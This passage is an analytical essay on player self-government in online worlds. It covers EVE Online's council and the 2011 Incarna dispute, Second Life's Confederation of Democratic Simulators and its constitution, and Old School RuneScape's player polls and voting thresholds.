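By the time the minutes came out, The Mittani was attacking CCP in public. In early September he wrote to his alliance that the company "seems hell-bent on running Eve Online into the ground", a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Eve Online stellar council head hits out at CCP*. He accused managers of depriving EVE's spaceship combat of developers to build Dust 514 and World of Darkness. He told the website Eurogamer that his views were "100 per cent representative" of the council, according to the player's blog *The cascade continues* (2011).

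Other members supported the complaint. According to Engadget, they knew how many developers CCP had assigned to its planned overhaul of null sec, and several objected publicly without revealing the number. Heard wrote on his blog that CCP had cut short the development of an earlier expansion, Dominion, and then cancelled the follow-up work. The critics also had a graph of daily logins. Every expansion since 2006 had brought players back, but Incarna had produced no measurable rise in logins.

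The Mittani had not planned to start the campaign in the press. In a message that Zirse (2011) reposted on 8 September in *The Mittani Declares War*, he said the council had been preparing a formal paper on the neglect of spaceships. He had expected CCP to take his post as a warning and make some concessions privately before the paper appeared. But Eurogamer picked up the post and other sites followed. He then asked his alliance to read and share the articles, reasoning that struggling gaming sites would keep covering a story that brought them readers.

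Rock Paper Shotgun's *Eve's CSM Fight Back, And Some Thoughts* doubted whether even Goonswarm could change the course of such a large company. On EVE's own forum, a player called Prince Kobol accused The Mittani of taking credit for complaints others had made for months, and argued that CCP would respond only if people left. Another player replied that The Mittani's real power was his ability to call for a mass cancellation.

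CCP published the delayed minutes four days after Eurogamer's story. Readers noticed the coincidence, although Xhagen's explanation concerned only the wording.

### The apology, the job cuts and the new plan

On 5 October Pétursson apologised to the players. In a letter quoted by Ten Ton Hammer, he took responsibility for the estrangement and admitted that he had been "arrogant when I should have been humble". CCP announced in a companion post, *EVE updating*, that every EVE development team would return to working on spaceships.

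Two weeks later, on 19 October, *CCP Focuses on the EVE Universe* (Svarthol, 2011) announced that the company would cut about a fifth of its jobs. *CCP's Petursson* (Nutt, 2011) calculated this as about 120 of CCP's 600 employees. Most of them worked in Atlanta, where CCP was developing World of Darkness. CCP released Crucible, the first expansion under the new plan, on 29 November, less than eight weeks after the apology.

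The number of customers CCP lost is uncertain, partly because the company had stopped issuing its quarterly economic report. The Nosy Gamer (2011) used login counts. The daily peak averaged 52,500 players on the six Sundays before the controversy and 49,400 in July, a fall of almost 6 per cent. Some of the missing players may have been playing less without cancelling.

Groen puts the loss at roughly 8 per cent of subscribers. He also writes that EVE had more than 500,000 subscribers in 2011, which seems too high. The Nosy Gamer estimated 370,000 to 380,000 accounts that summer from the size of a CCP giveaway, and the turnout figures for the 2012 election imply about 355,000 eligible accounts. On the blogger's estimate, 8 per cent would be about 30,000 accounts, worth around $450,000 a month at the full price. Pétursson told the games publication Develop, in an interview reported by MCV, that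 EVE still ended 2011 with more subscribers than it had in January, though fewer than at its summer peak.

### What changed CCP's mind

There are two competing explanations for CCP's change of mind. The first is that the council turned the players' anger into terms that CCP could accept. The second is that CCP gave way because it was losing revenue, and the council only shielded it from criticism by vouching for plans nobody else could see. Groen gives weight to both the council's leverage and the cancellations.

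CCP's internal records could show which of these explanations is right. If its plans included ships or ammunition for sale just before the meeting but not just after it, the council probably caused the change. Daily cancellation figures, with customers' reasons, would show whether the July statement persuaded people to stay. If managers had decided to return to working on spaceships before 5 September, The Mittani's press campaign cannot have caused that decision. The public evidence consists of login counts, official statements and the recollections of people with reputations to protect.

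This evidence gives the council a good claim to some of the July terms. CCP acknowledged in its own statement that the council had helped it understand why players were so attached to ship spinning. In October Pétursson admitted to Nutt (2011), in *CCP*, that people inside and outside the company had warned against removing such things, and that CCP had dismissed the warnings as "noise in the channel". In a Eurogamer interview, quoted by players in *CCP Hillmar Interview*, he said that CCP's community staff had known about many of the mistakes but worked too far from the decision-makers. The council could give the senior producer the same warnings face to face, but it got the emergency meeting only after players had protested and cancelled their subscriptions.

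Lost revenue is the better explanation for the change of direction in October. The July agreement did not move any developers back to spaceships. According to The Mittani, the council had pressed for better spaceship combat at its regular summit in May and left believing that CCP would deal with some of the main problems. CCP reassigned its teams about five months later, after losing customers. In PC Gamer's *EVE Online's Kristoffer Touborg*, the CCP developer Kristoffer Touborg called the decision "completely reactionary" and said the company had seen that its customers disliked where it was going. The Mittani had told Gamereactor in July, before his own campaign, that "CCP listens to unsubs", meaning cancellations.

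Protest may not account for all of the lost revenue, though. Engadget's columnist thought players had little reason to log in because Incarna gave them nothing to do, so some may have left out of boredom rather than anger. CCP also said that three large projects had stretched its resources too thin. The salaries of 120 people would probably have cost more than $450,000 a month, which is consistent with that explanation.

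The charge that the council protected CCP from criticism is partly fair, because Gylfason used its endorsement to avoid a difficult question. But the council's statement was much harsher than a company seeking protection would want, and ten weeks later its chairman was denouncing CCP in the press. The endorsement doesn't seem to have calmed players for long. The Nosy Gamer found that activity stabilised for about a week after 2 July, then fell again until CCP revived a recruitment promotion on 20 July.

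In a roughly comparable quarrel in 2010, CCP changed some of its priorities after an uproar over its refusal to repair old features, even though, by its own account, subscriptions were still growing from year to year. The Mittani called this possibly the fifth council's finest moment. The episode suggests that publicity could influence CCP without a fall in subscriptions. But the victory did not last, and by September 2011 the sixth council was again complaining that CCP launched features and then abandoned them.

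Cancellations therefore probably explain most of CCP's change of direction, while the council probably explains some of the specific terms. Managers could see from the loss of thousands of subscriptions that something was wrong, but they could not have learned from it that players missed being able to spin their ships.

### Disputes that the 2011 agreement left open

In the forum thread about the minutes, a player called Florestan Bronstein pointed out a loophole in the principle that players who spend money should not gain an unfair advantage over those who spend time. Someone with cash could buy PLEX, a token for game time, and sell it to another player for game money. The buyer could exchange it for Aurum and spend that in the shop. Every item would then be available to people who never spent a dollar, so CCP could sell overpowered weapons and still claim to have kept to the principle.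 Bronstein thought the council's arguments, as reported in the minutes, did not close this loophole.

Gylfason had defended PLEX in much the same way at the July press conference. He argued that CCP created no game money when somebody bought a token, because the money came from another player.

The trade in skill points, which began in 2016, raised the same problem. A newcomer with cash can sell PLEX and quickly buy skills that would otherwise take a long time to train. CCP could argue that another player had put in the time, but someone who had welcomed the 2011 agreement might still think it ruled out this kind of advantage. The company had agreed to discuss such grey areas with the council early, but it kept the right to decide.

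In 2026 the company publicised an update, Cradle of War, that weakened the large alliances by making it harder for them to rush fleets across space. Wilhelm2451, a Goonswarm member, called this "nerfing null sec". Null sec candidates won six of the ten elected seats that November, but a majority on an advisory council cannot block an update. It is unclear whether the council objected. Some members may have thought the change was good for the game, and any argument they had with developers may still be confidential.

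### The buyout and job cuts of 2026

Pétursson was still chief executive when Pearl Abyss sold the company in the spring of 2026. Pearl Abyss had disclosed the sale by 30 April, and Fenris Creations (2026) announced its new name and independence on 6 May. The price was $120 million, paid partly in cash. The new owners are the company's senior managers and a group of long-term investors. Google also took a minority stake, whose size was not in the announcement, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind agreed to do AI research on an offline copy of EVE.

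The announcement said that the transition "does not involve restructuring or layoffs". Pétursson, writing as Hilmar (2026), repeated those words in *A New Era*, a letter to players. He also promised to be as open as possible in the days ahead and to answer the questions he could.

On 5 November the company cut nine jobs on EVE Frontier, a separate survival game. On 30 November it announced 25 more cuts in Reykjavik and proposed others in London, where it still had to consult staff. The 25 jobs equal about 15 per cent of the Icelandic parent company's 165 employees at the end of 2025, according to filings that The Nosy Gamer examined.

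The November cuts fell mainly on Frontier and on EVE Vanguard, a shooter. A community manager said on Reddit that the main EVE team was "minimally affected" (Kaser, 2026, *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*). As in 2011, people working on the company's newer projects lost their jobs while EVE was largely spared.

Fenris had already defended its earlier statement when it made the first cuts. According to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026), the company said the statement had reflected its plans at the time of independence and that later decisions responded to Frontier's needs. Read literally, the May statement covered only the change of ownership and made no promise about the following winter. But employees and players could reasonably have taken it as reassurance about jobs, and the first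 cuts came one day short of six months later.

They had also had some warning. On 30 April Pearl Abyss had said that "persistent operating losses" at CCP were burdening its finances, but a week later Pétursson wrote that the company "remains profitable". The blogger wilhelm2451 concluded in *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems* (2026) that one of them was probably lying, and suspected Pétursson. The two may have meant different periods, since Pearl Abyss was describing the years after it bought CCP and Pétursson was emphasising a strong end to 2025. Even so, "remains" is hard to reconcile with persistent losses.

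The May announcement, Pétursson's letter and the statement of 30 November do not mention the council, so they do not show whether the company consulted council members, or told them in advance, about the sale, Google's investment or the job cuts. Confidentiality could explain the silence about the sale, since Pearl Abyss had to disclose the deal in regulatory filings and had good reason to keep it from outsiders until then. The council's current rules provide for consultation on the game's long-term priorities but give members no say in who owns the company or whom it employs.

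## Self-government on land rented from Second Life

In 2004, a group of Second Life residents rented land from the platform's operator, Linden Lab, and formed a government for the people who lived on it. EVE Online's council, by contrast, advises the game's operator. The Second Life community began as Neualtenburg, is now called the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS), and still chooses its officials twice a year.

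### Landlords and tenants

Linden Lab divides Second Life into square regions, 256 metres on each side, which residents call "sims", short for simulators. The Yale Law Journal article *Virtual World Feudalism* explains that residents can buy a whole region or a smaller plot, and then owe the company a monthly "tier fee". When the article appeared, the fee for a region was $195.

Someone who holds a private region is its estate owner. The software gives estate owners some of Linden Lab's powers within their own regions. An estate owner can transfer a parcel to another resident, take it back, ban visitors and appoint managers. Residents who take a parcel control most of its settings, such as who may build there. They pay the estate owner every month, and the estate owner pays Linden Lab.

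Linden Lab mostly leaves landlords and tenants to settle their own disputes, which its terms of service did not cover, according to Stanford Law School's *This is Not a Game*. The company also planned to let private estates resolve other complaints in their own way. *Linden Lab Takes Big Step Toward Private Legal Systems and Governments*, on the legal blog Virtually Blind, welcomed the plan because estate owners could then enforce contracts by threatening to take away people's land.

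Frank Lardner, a resident who studied Second Life's communities, compared estate owners to feudal lords who held their power from a sovereign in return for rent (*Feudal System with potential for federations emerging*, 2005). Lardner added that the owners had no power outside their own regions except persuasion. The CDS replaced the lord with an elected government, but that government's power had the same limit.

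### From a borrowed hillside to a private region

In the summer of 2004 a Linden Lab employee invited residents to propose projects for the snow-covered part of the company's own land. About twenty people worked on a plan for a medieval Bavarian town, which Ulrika Zugzwang and Kendra Bancroft presented. According to the community's history on Fandom, a wiki host, the company leased them about a third of a region called Anzere for four months. They had to pay monthly fees and could not resell the land.

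Zugzwang wanted the people who made the town to own it together. In *Neualtenburg Constitution* (Zugzwang, 2004), the forum discussion that began the drafting, she contrasted this with shopping malls whose owners charged individual artisans for space. Bancroft suggested a government of guilds for artists and merchants, with a judiciary to mediate between them. The resulting constitution set up an elected assembly, a council of judges, and an Artisanal Collective of builders and programmers that also managed the money.

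Linden Lab renewed the lease once, then stopped supporting such projects because other residents complained of favouritism. In the spring of 2005 the town moved to a private region and began paying for it like any other customer, which made it less dependent on the company's goodwill. In Anzere, anyone willing to help could be a citizen, including people who gave work and no money, but after the move citizens had to hold land and pay a monthly fee.

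### Citizens and elections

The same rule applies today under the Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *CDS Constitution*, which defines a citizen as a resident to whom the CDS has granted land, for as long as they hold it. Land is cheap to acquire. The CDS's *General CDS Covenants* set no price for a parcel beyond the first month's fee, and the Fandom history mentions plots of 16 square metres. Citizens can vote once they have held land for 28 days and paid their fees.

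Each real person may hold only one citizenship, however much land or however many accounts they have. This is fairer than EVE's one vote per paid account, but it is hard to enforce when members know one another mostly by invented names. Zugzwang, who designed and ran the first election in January 2005, found evidence that somebody had voted with a second account, but the ballot was too anonymous for her to identify the voter.

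Voters in that election ranked parties, called factions. Zugzwang (2005) reported in *Election Results* that the Social Democratic Faction won four seats with 14 votes and the Moderate People's Party won three with 9. The Sainte-Laguë method, used to share out the seats, divides each party's total by 1, 3, 5 and so on as it wins seats, and gives each new seat to the party with the highest result.

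Zugzwang had also put an ineligible joke party on the ballot to see how people would vote tactically. She calculated that it would have won two of the seven seats with less than 12 per cent of the points, and concluded that the method favoured small parties too much. In fact, the joke party would have won only one seat. After each seat, she had divided a figure that she had already divided, instead of the party's original total. The mistake did not affect the real result. Nobody in the discussion noticed it, and one of the newly elected members praised the system as the fairest possible. The community of two dozen people had no other expert on elections who could check her work.

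Control of the assembly changed hands. The Moderates won three of the five seats in August 2005 (Zugzwang 2005, *Election Results*) but only one in January 2006, when a new faction and the Social Democrats won two each. The January election was the first without full turnout, as only 20 of 26 citizens, or 77 per cent, voted (Zugzwang 2006, *Election Results*).

Candidates have been able to stand without a faction since 2010. Voters now rank the candidates, and the CDS counts the ballots by single transferable vote, as EVE does. If all 75 citizens recorded in May 2026 had voted in an election for a five-member assembly, 13 votes would have guaranteed a seat.

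### The assembly, the Chancellor and the council

The Representative Assembly has five members, who serve for six months. They pass laws, approve the budget and confirm appointments to the council of judges. An ordinary law needs three votes and a constitutional amendment needs four. The assembly must meet at least monthly and publish how each member voted.

The citizens elect a Chancellor for the same six months. The Chancellor decides how to use land, spends the money the assembly has approved, and appoints the estate managers, volunteers and officials who look after the regions. The Chancellor may take back a citizen's parcel for a public purpose, but must pay compensation and leave the citizen with some land. The Chancellor must also attend the assembly once a month and answer any citizen's questions. Four members of the assembly can dismiss the Chancellor at any time.

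The third branch, the Scientific Council, has three to seven unelected members. The council chooses them and the assembly confirms them. They interpret the constitution, hear disputes, run elections, moderate the forum and review every ban of a citizen from the regions. According to the CDS's *Guide for New Citizens*, they serve until they resign, give up their citizenship or are impeached.

The Scientific Council has more power over legislation than its judicial role suggests. It may veto a bill that conflicts with the constitution. It may also send back a law that it considers contrary to the community's best interests, and the assembly then needs four votes to pass it again. The unelected council can therefore block any law that passed by three votes to two, even if it finds the law constitutional.

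The Chancellor's veto has a similar effect, since the assembly needs four votes to override it. The constitution is inconsistent about who makes the final decision on a veto. The article on the Chancellor gives that decision to the assembly, but the article on the Scientific Council lets the council "uphold or override" the veto when the assembly asks to set it aside. If the two bodies disagreed, the council would presumably decide, because it is responsible for interpreting the constitution.

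### One law, from proposal to enforcement

The CDS could not pay its own rent if citizens did not pay theirs. It therefore has a Tier Collection and Land Reclamation Act, which sets out how to collect fees and take back land from people who fall behind. If the assembly wanted to shorten the time allowed for late payment, the change would go through these stages:

1. A citizen suggests the change, and an assembly member or the assembly's leader puts it on the agenda.
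2. The assembly debates it at a meeting open to citizens and visitors. At least three of the five members must vote for it.
3. The CDS posts the new law on its website. The Chancellor then has seven days to announce a veto on the forum and give reasons.
4. The assembly's archivist also sends the law to the Scientific Council. It takes effect automatically unless a council member flags it for review within seven days.
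5. The estate managers apply it. If a citizen still does not pay, the CDS can take back the parcel with the ordinary tools that Linden Lab gives every landlord.
6. A citizen who thinks the officials broke the law can petition the Scientific Council, which must take up the petition at its next regular meeting and explain its decision.

A citizen who loses their last parcel also loses their vote. The constitution forbids this without a trial or the person's consent, but it counts failure to answer a notice within a reasonable time as consent. Someone who has stopped logging in can therefore lose their citizenship without a trial.

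LambdaMOO's voters depended on the wizards, but the CDS appoints the people who hold its tools and can replace most of them within six months. Those tools are few. The Fandom history acknowledges that the government can reclaim land and keep people out but can fine only those who want to stay. It has rarely had much to collect. In May 2026 citizens owed 8,924 Linden dollars in late fees, or about $36.

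### The account that holds the land

Linden Lab deals with account holders and does not recognise the CDS as the owner of anything. The regions belong to an account called Rudeen Edo, which is held by Sudane Erato, who was already the treasurer in 2005.

In December of that year, after Lardner (2005) posted a summary in *RFC* of how the town worked, a newcomer called Aaron Lightworker asked whether the estate owner could take back everyone's land or sell the whole region, and what would happen if the owner vanished. Aliasi Stonebender, another citizen, replied that Linden Lab knew about the town's status and that "there would be a reckoning" if Erato tried to sell it.

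Gwyneth Llewelyn, who had led the first assembly, was more candid and said Lightworker was right on both points. Linden Lab required a single account and did not allow people to share its password. The citizens had considered setting up an international company to hold the land, so that its board could replace whoever ran the account, but decided this was too much trouble for a bill of $195 a month. They would also have had to reveal their real identities to one another, and those outside the United States would have had to get their documents certified at an American embassy. Instead, they trusted Erato and declared in their laws that the town belonged to all its citizens, which Llewelyn called a social solution rather than a technological one.

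In September 2006 the assembly replaced some of this trust with rules. The CDS's *NL 5-6 Estate Owner Act*, updated in 2020, requires a two-thirds vote of everyone in government to appoint an estate owner, or six to nine votes when nine to thirteen people are in office. The estate owner serves for life, receives no pay and must keep a separate account as the community's bank. The same majority can remove an estate owner for cause.

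The act also covers what happens if the estate owner disappears. At least two trusted people must know how to reach the owner outside Second Life. If nobody can reach the owner for 30 days, the head of the Scientific Council may activate a contingency plan, and the government must meet within another ten days to choose a successor.

These provisions deal better with illness or death than with theft. Even an estate owner removed for cause stays in place for a three-month transition, which prevents a gap in payments but leaves a dishonest owner in control. The CDS also cannot move the regions to another account by vote alone, because it would need the estate owner's cooperation or Linden Lab's help. Llewelyn reported in 2005 that the company would readily transfer ownership if the citizens wished, but this assurance gave them no right to a transfer.

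The timetable could also be too slow. At the end of April 2026 the account held US$1,011, roughly one month's charges. If the estate owner vanished, that money might run out before the 40 days had passed, unless the account had another means of payment.

The act requires the estate owner to report every month to the treasurer, but this safeguard provides little protection because the guide for new citizens names Erato as both. The monthly accounts Erato publishes protect citizens better, since they include Linden Lab's own statement and a list of individual payments. Anyone can use them to check whether the rent has been paid, although only after the fact.

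Linden Lab has authority over the estate owner. The constitution requires all branches of government to uphold both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Second Life terms of service "without exception", but does not specify which takes precedence. Article 17 of the Declaration forbids taking anyone's property arbitrarily, while the terms of service let Linden Lab close an account for any reason. The Scientific Council could rule that the Declaration takes precedence, but its ruling would not make Linden Lab reopen a closed account.

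### The founders leave

The threat in 2006 came from the people who had built the town. The only detailed account is the Fandom history, which comes from the side that stayed. According to that history, Zugzwang deleted buildings on public land and other people's objects early that year, attacked the community in forums and interviews, and made "pseudo-legalistic threats". Public hearings did not settle the dispute. By June the citizens had replaced all the structures, and on 18 June they renamed the town Neufreistadt. By then both founders had split from the other residents.

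The history does not give Zugzwang's reasons, so it can't be taken as a fair verdict on her. Its conclusion fits either version of events: the community should have no "unwritten agreements", however respected the citizen. Since residents keep the copyright in what they make, a founder who built much of a town without licensing the work in writing could have a strong claim to its buildings even after losing every vote.

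The CDS now keeps its historic buildings and trees in a separate archive account and has a law on licensing and backup copies of public property. Without licences, the community had been vulnerable to everyone who had built something for it, as well as to the one person who held title through the estate owner's account.

### Ashcroft Burnham's courts

The quarrel convinced many citizens that the Scientific Council needed proper procedures for trials. In the summer of 2006 a resident called Ashcroft Burnham, an English barrister, proposed a professional judiciary. Judges would serve for life and decide which candidates were qualified to join them. They could overturn laws and ban citizens. A panel elected by the citizens could review their conduct but not change their decisions.

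The assembly approved the plan in October, and Burnham became Chief Judge. He also wrote a code of procedure of more than 100 pages for the community, which had 26 citizens in January. Most candidates for judge had real-life legal experience.

Beathan Vale led the opposition. In real life he was Benjamin Cushman, a lawyer in Olympia, Washington, who had helped an American Indian tribe set up its courts. The ABA Journal's *Fantasy Life, Real Law* reported in March 2007 that Burnham favoured the English common law, while Vale wanted something closer to the US Supreme Court. Vale's more serious objection was that the only judge was choosing his own colleagues and that nobody supervised him, which would have been hard to defend in either legal tradition.

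Burnham's supporters also had a reasonable case, because independent courts must be able to rule against the government, and a citizen facing expulsion from a small community may have good reason to fear judges who are friends of the accuser. But independent courts usually have some outside control over who becomes a judge, and the plan provided very little. It also concentrated power in people with legal training.

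A special commission heard the citizens' views but could not agree on a recommendation. In December 2006 and January 2007 the assembly repealed the constitutional amendment, replaced the long code with a shorter one and returned judicial powers to the Scientific Council. Vale had won, but the affair was still controversial in mid-2007, according to the history.

The experiment lasted about three months. LambdaMOO's voters never gave a similar court the two-thirds majority it needed, but the CDS needed only two-thirds of its small assembly. It could therefore adopt a bad plan quickly and abandon it almost as easily.

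### Later revisions

The government originally had no executive because its designers feared a single leader. They found that nobody had the power to carry out decisions and that the assembly was spending its meetings on trivial matters. In the second half of 2006, the assembly created the office of Chancellor and chose who would fill it. The Artisanal Collective lost most of its powers to the new office and ended in March 2007. Since 2010, the citizens have elected the Chancellor directly.

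The Scientific Council's role in legislation took much longer to change. Until 2022 the constitution required it to approve every bill. In *Proposed Constitutional Amendment* (2006), Claude Desmoulins, who led the assembly, suggested that bills become law unless a citizen asked for a review. Desmoulins pointed out that the assembly met weekly and the council monthly. Dianne Mechanique replied that a second chamber existed to provide "sober second thought", and that a period of rapid change was the worst time to remove it.

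Llewelyn then revealed that the Scientific Council had never met in 15 months. It had only one voting member, and most bills had passed without formal approval. Its one veto was of a bill that clearly broke the constitution. The safeguard had existed mostly on paper, and Llewelyn proposed replacing it with a short deadline for objections.

The CDS's *Constitution Previous Version (valid to 09/11/2022)*, which applied until September 2022, still had the old requirement. The current constitution has a seven-day limit much like the one Llewelyn wanted. It also reduces the Scientific Council from a maximum of nine voting members to seven, requires it to give reasons for its decisions, and lets just over a quarter of citizens start impeachment proceedings by petition. Previously, only officials could start them.

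The CDS's own publications are partly out of date. Its essay *Democracy in the Metaverse* describes the Scientific Council as it was before 2022 and says that the assembly can impeach a member without giving a reason. The present constitution requires "serious, intentional or repeated" misconduct. The CDS's code of laws lists an amendment that limits Chancellors to two consecutive terms, but the constitution contains no such limit. To find out the rules, a citizen would have to compare several documents or ask the Scientific Council.

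### Seventy-five citizens and six regions

The CDS opened a second region, Colonia Nova, in October 2006 and had five by June 2009. The next month it merged with Al Andalus, another Second Life community, which brought it to eleven regions and doubled its population. The merger ended after a year, and the CDS went back to five regions. It later added a sixth, Friedsee. In May 2026 it had 75 citizens, almost three times as many as in January 2006 but spread over six times as much land.

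Neualtenburg's finances have always been modest. According to Lardner's summary, it took in $1,743 in the first eleven months of 2005 and had $160 left after expenses. Most of that surplus came from a founder's gift worth $123.

The Confederation of Democratic Simulators' *Financial Reports For the Month of April 2026* (2026) cover the first five months of a six-month term. The community spent about 1.44 million Linden dollars in those months, 96 per cent of which it paid to Linden Lab for land. Events and advertising cost 14,395 Linden dollars, or 1 per cent. Officials asked the treasurer to pay for a device that supplies skis, a concert at an ice-skating party, and the prize in a photography contest. The assembly controls the budget, but it mostly decides how much land to keep and what to charge for it.

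Some regions subsidise others. In May 2026 the fees due from Locus Amoenus came to 216 per cent of its cost, and those from Neufreistadt to 126 per cent. The other four did not cover their costs, and Friedsee recovered only 60 per cent. An ordinary landlord might close Friedsee, but although the CDS has a law for giving up regions, the citizens who live there can vote against using it.

Fees due across all six regions covered 104 per cent of the rent. That small surplus depended on new, lower rates from Linden Lab, which the accounts record for Locus Amoenus and Friedsee from late April and early May. If Locus Amoenus had cost as much as each of the other three full-sized regions, and Friedsee had stayed at its April rate, the fees would have covered only about 88 per cent of the rent.

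The CDS's cash fell from 2.40 million Linden dollars in June 2025 (CDS, *Financial Reports For the Month of June 2025*, 2025) to 1.98 million, or about $7,650, in April 2026. That would pay the rent for eight months if all income stopped, or cover losses at the recent rate for about four years. The CDS had no debts, so it was in no immediate danger.

Finding people to serve in government may be harder than finding money. The constitution requires at least nine people to fill its three branches, which is one citizen in eight, and bars anyone from serving in two of them. SL Newser's *CDS Election Results* (2019) reported that in November 2019 six people stood for the five assembly seats and only one for Chancellor. When there are no more candidates than places, the CDS declares the candidates elected without a vote.

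The CDS's *CDSL 43-01 Election Procedures Act* sets out what happens if nobody volunteers to be Chancellor, even after two calls for candidates. The previous Chancellor can stay on as a caretaker, or the leader of the assembly can take over essential duties. These rules keep the government running, but an election loses much of its purpose when citizens have no choice of candidates.

### What twenty-two years of survival prove

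Supporters of the CDS attribute its longevity to democracy. The blog post *four years of virtual democracy* (2008) argued that most projects in Second Life collapse when their leader loses interest, whereas elections let new people take over from tired ones. The evidence since then has largely supported this. The community has lost both founders, dissolved a merger and abolished two branches of government, yet its 44th assembly took office in December 2025.

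However, the position of estate owner, on which everything else depends, has not changed hands as the argument predicts. Rudeen Edo held the land in 2005 and still received Linden Lab's bill in 2026. The community has replaced every other leader through laws and elections, but it has had the same reliable landlord throughout. Its survival is good evidence that Erato deserved the citizens' trust, but weaker evidence that the CDS could manage without her.

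The survival of one democratic community, the CDS, does not show that democracy helps communities last. Some estates with a single owner have also survived for many years, and nobody has counted how many of each kind failed. Some residents may stay in the CDS for the politics, while others may tolerate the politics because they like their neighbours and the Tuscan scenery. A fair comparison would follow estates of similar size and age and record what happened when their founders left.

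The CDS's small size has probably helped. Citizens can question the Chancellor in person, and a bad law affects only a few dozen people, who can easily repeal it. Another advantage, as Lardner pointed out in 2005, was that each person had little to lose even in the worst outcome. For the same reason, the CDS is a limited guide to governing a world in which people earn their living.

The CDS gives its citizens more control over their surroundings than EVE's players have ever had. They decide what neighbours may build, who manages the land and when to expel someone. But to Linden Lab they are collectively one customer, billed about $950 a month. The CDS describes itself in *Democracy in the Metaverse* as a model of "digital sovereignty". Its citizens have achieved something valuable by governing themselves well, but "sovereignty" is the wrong word because they rent their land.

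### What residents had beyond their own land

Residents have influenced Linden Lab mainly by complaining in public. Their first large protest came in 2003, the year Second Life opened. At the time, the company charged a recurring tax in Linden dollars on the objects people built, so the most ambitious builders paid the most. Residents recreating American landmarks in an area called Americana covered it with giant crates of tea, imitating the Boston Tea Party, and put up signs against the tax.

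Linden Lab abolished the tax around the end of the year and began charging for land instead. The protest may have hurried the decision, but the company also had its own reasons. The tax penalised the builders who made its world attractive, and charging for land brought in a steady income. The land fees that the CDS collects and pays every month originated with that change.

In the spring of 2007, several thousand residents signed an open letter asking Linden Lab to fix crashes, lost possessions and other faults before adding new features. The company's chief technology officer, Cory Ondrejka, publicly acknowledged the problems and described the work under way. The signers had no representatives to follow up, whereas EVE's players had a council that could raise such a demand again at its next meeting.

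Any resident could, however, question Linden Lab employees, who for several years held regular office hours inside Second Life. The company later replaced most of these with user groups on particular subjects, and has more recently held round tables at which senior managers answer residents' questions. Such meetings can be useful to both sides, especially on technical faults that residents notice first. But residents who attend speak only for themselves, and the company chooses the subjects and decides what to do afterwards.

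Linden Lab appears never to have had an elected council of residents. By the five tests of power, its meetings only let people get some information and make proposals.

The CDS had elected officials and a specific request, so it might have been expected to fill part of this gap. In 2005 Llewelyn wrote that the citizens were often in touch with Linden Lab about the difficulty of holding land in common, and expected better tools as the community grew. Linden Lab has since let estate owners delegate more of their work, but the CDS's law still lists paying the monthly bill as a task the estate owner cannot delegate.

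## Votes that operators promised to obey

The operators of three virtual worlds promised to obey their users' votes, whereas Linden Lab heard Second Life's residents at meetings and then decided for itself. Jagex promised that polls would decide what it added to Old School RuneScape. In A Tale in the Desert, players vote on laws that the developers write into the game's code. Decentraland's landowners and token holders vote on how to spend a common fund and on changes to the programs that record who owns land.

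### Old School RuneScape's polls

RuneScape is an online fantasy game in which players train skills, fight monsters and trade. In 2013 its maker, the British company Jagex, asked players whether to revive the 2007 version of the game, and they voted for it. Jagex then announced regular polls on what to change, beginning with a shortlist of ideas from its feedback forum. Jagex's *Polling Changes*, a post from October 2022, restates the original promise that "we wouldn't make any design changes without your vote".

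Jagex's *Polling charter* sets out the voting rules as of December 2026. Voters need a paid membership, at least 25 hours of play and a total skill level of 300. A proposal passes if more than 70 per cent of the votes are in favour. Until 2022, proposals needed 75 per cent.

In *Poll System Improvements*, Jagex promises to build the winning proposals from "lock-in" polls, but not those from "greenlight" polls on early ideas or from casual opinion polls. A big update can go through two votes. For example, Jagex might first ask whether players want a new raid, a difficult battle for a group. If they do, it builds most of the raid, collects comments, and holds a second poll on the rewards.

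Jagex has abided by a vote against a major proposal. In July 2019 it asked players whether to add a new skill called Warding. Jagex's *Warding Poll Results* (2019) reports that 82,633 people voted yes and 41,726 voted no, in the largest poll on new content the game had held. Jagex did not add the skill, because the 66.4 per cent in favour fell short of the 75 per cent then required. For Warding to pass, 10,637 of the no voters would have had to vote yes, and the proposal would also have failed under the present rule.

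The charter also lists what Jagex will not poll, including bug fixes, holiday events, separate game modes, the appearance of items, the user interface, accessibility, and the price of membership. Jagex exempts tutorials because the new players they are meant for cannot vote. The broadest exemption covers "integrity and balancing" changes, which Jagex makes to keep the game fair even when most voters would object. For example, it may weaken an item that is too powerful or remove a spot where players can safely attack a monster. Jagex says it will keep such changes minimal, but it decides which changes qualify.

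### How a supermajority protects the existing game

A rule that requires more than half of the votes favours whatever already exists. If a proposal needs a share *t* of the votes, opponents can stop it with roughly 1 − *t*. The exact numbers for a poll with 10,000 yes and no votes are:

| Rule | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5,001 | 5,000 |
| Two yes votes for every no (LambdaMOO) | 6,667 | 3,334 |
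| More than 70 per cent (RuneScape since 2022) | 7,001 | 3,000 |
| At least 75 per cent (RuneScape before 2022) | 7,500 | 2,501 |

A 75 per cent threshold requires three supporters for every opponent. This bias against change is sensible in a game that exists because people wanted an old version back. Players have spent years on their characters, and a new overpowered weapon can make much of that work pointless within a week.

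The same bias works against minorities who want something new. Jagex's *Polling PvP Updates* (2019) discusses complaints of "spite voting" from players who enjoy fighting one another. These players suspected that people who preferred fighting monsters voted down rewards meant for player fighters, even though they could have ignored them. A high threshold that protects a minority from changes it dislikes also lets another minority block the changes it wants. Jagex can now limit a question to players who have tried the relevant content, though it says it will mainly do so in surveys and opinion polls.

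When Jagex lowered the threshold from 75 to 70 per cent in 2022, it argued that the old rule gave too much power to a few people. Fewer than 6 per cent of active members voted, it said, so 1.5 per cent could stop an update. At the same turnout, the new rule raises that figure only to 1.8 per cent, and 4.2 per cent of members can pass a change that applies to everyone. Low turnout is a reason to doubt any result, whichever side wins. The proposals that narrowly missed 75 per cent gave Jagex a better argument, because their failure disappointed a large majority of voters.

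A supermajority requirement doesn't stop an operator from putting a rejected idea to the vote again in new forms until one passes.

### A sword that failed and a threshold that fell

In about 2020 Jagex added Vesta's longsword (VLS) to the game, although voters had rejected it. According to one angry thread, it had failed three polls. JagexSween, a staff member, replied that the company had offered it in a different setting, as something players could buy. Jagex later removed the activity the sword belonged to, which left its owners with nowhere to use it. The company could delete the sword and refund them, or make it usable elsewhere. It proposed allowing the sword only in fights between players, on the servers set aside for such fights.

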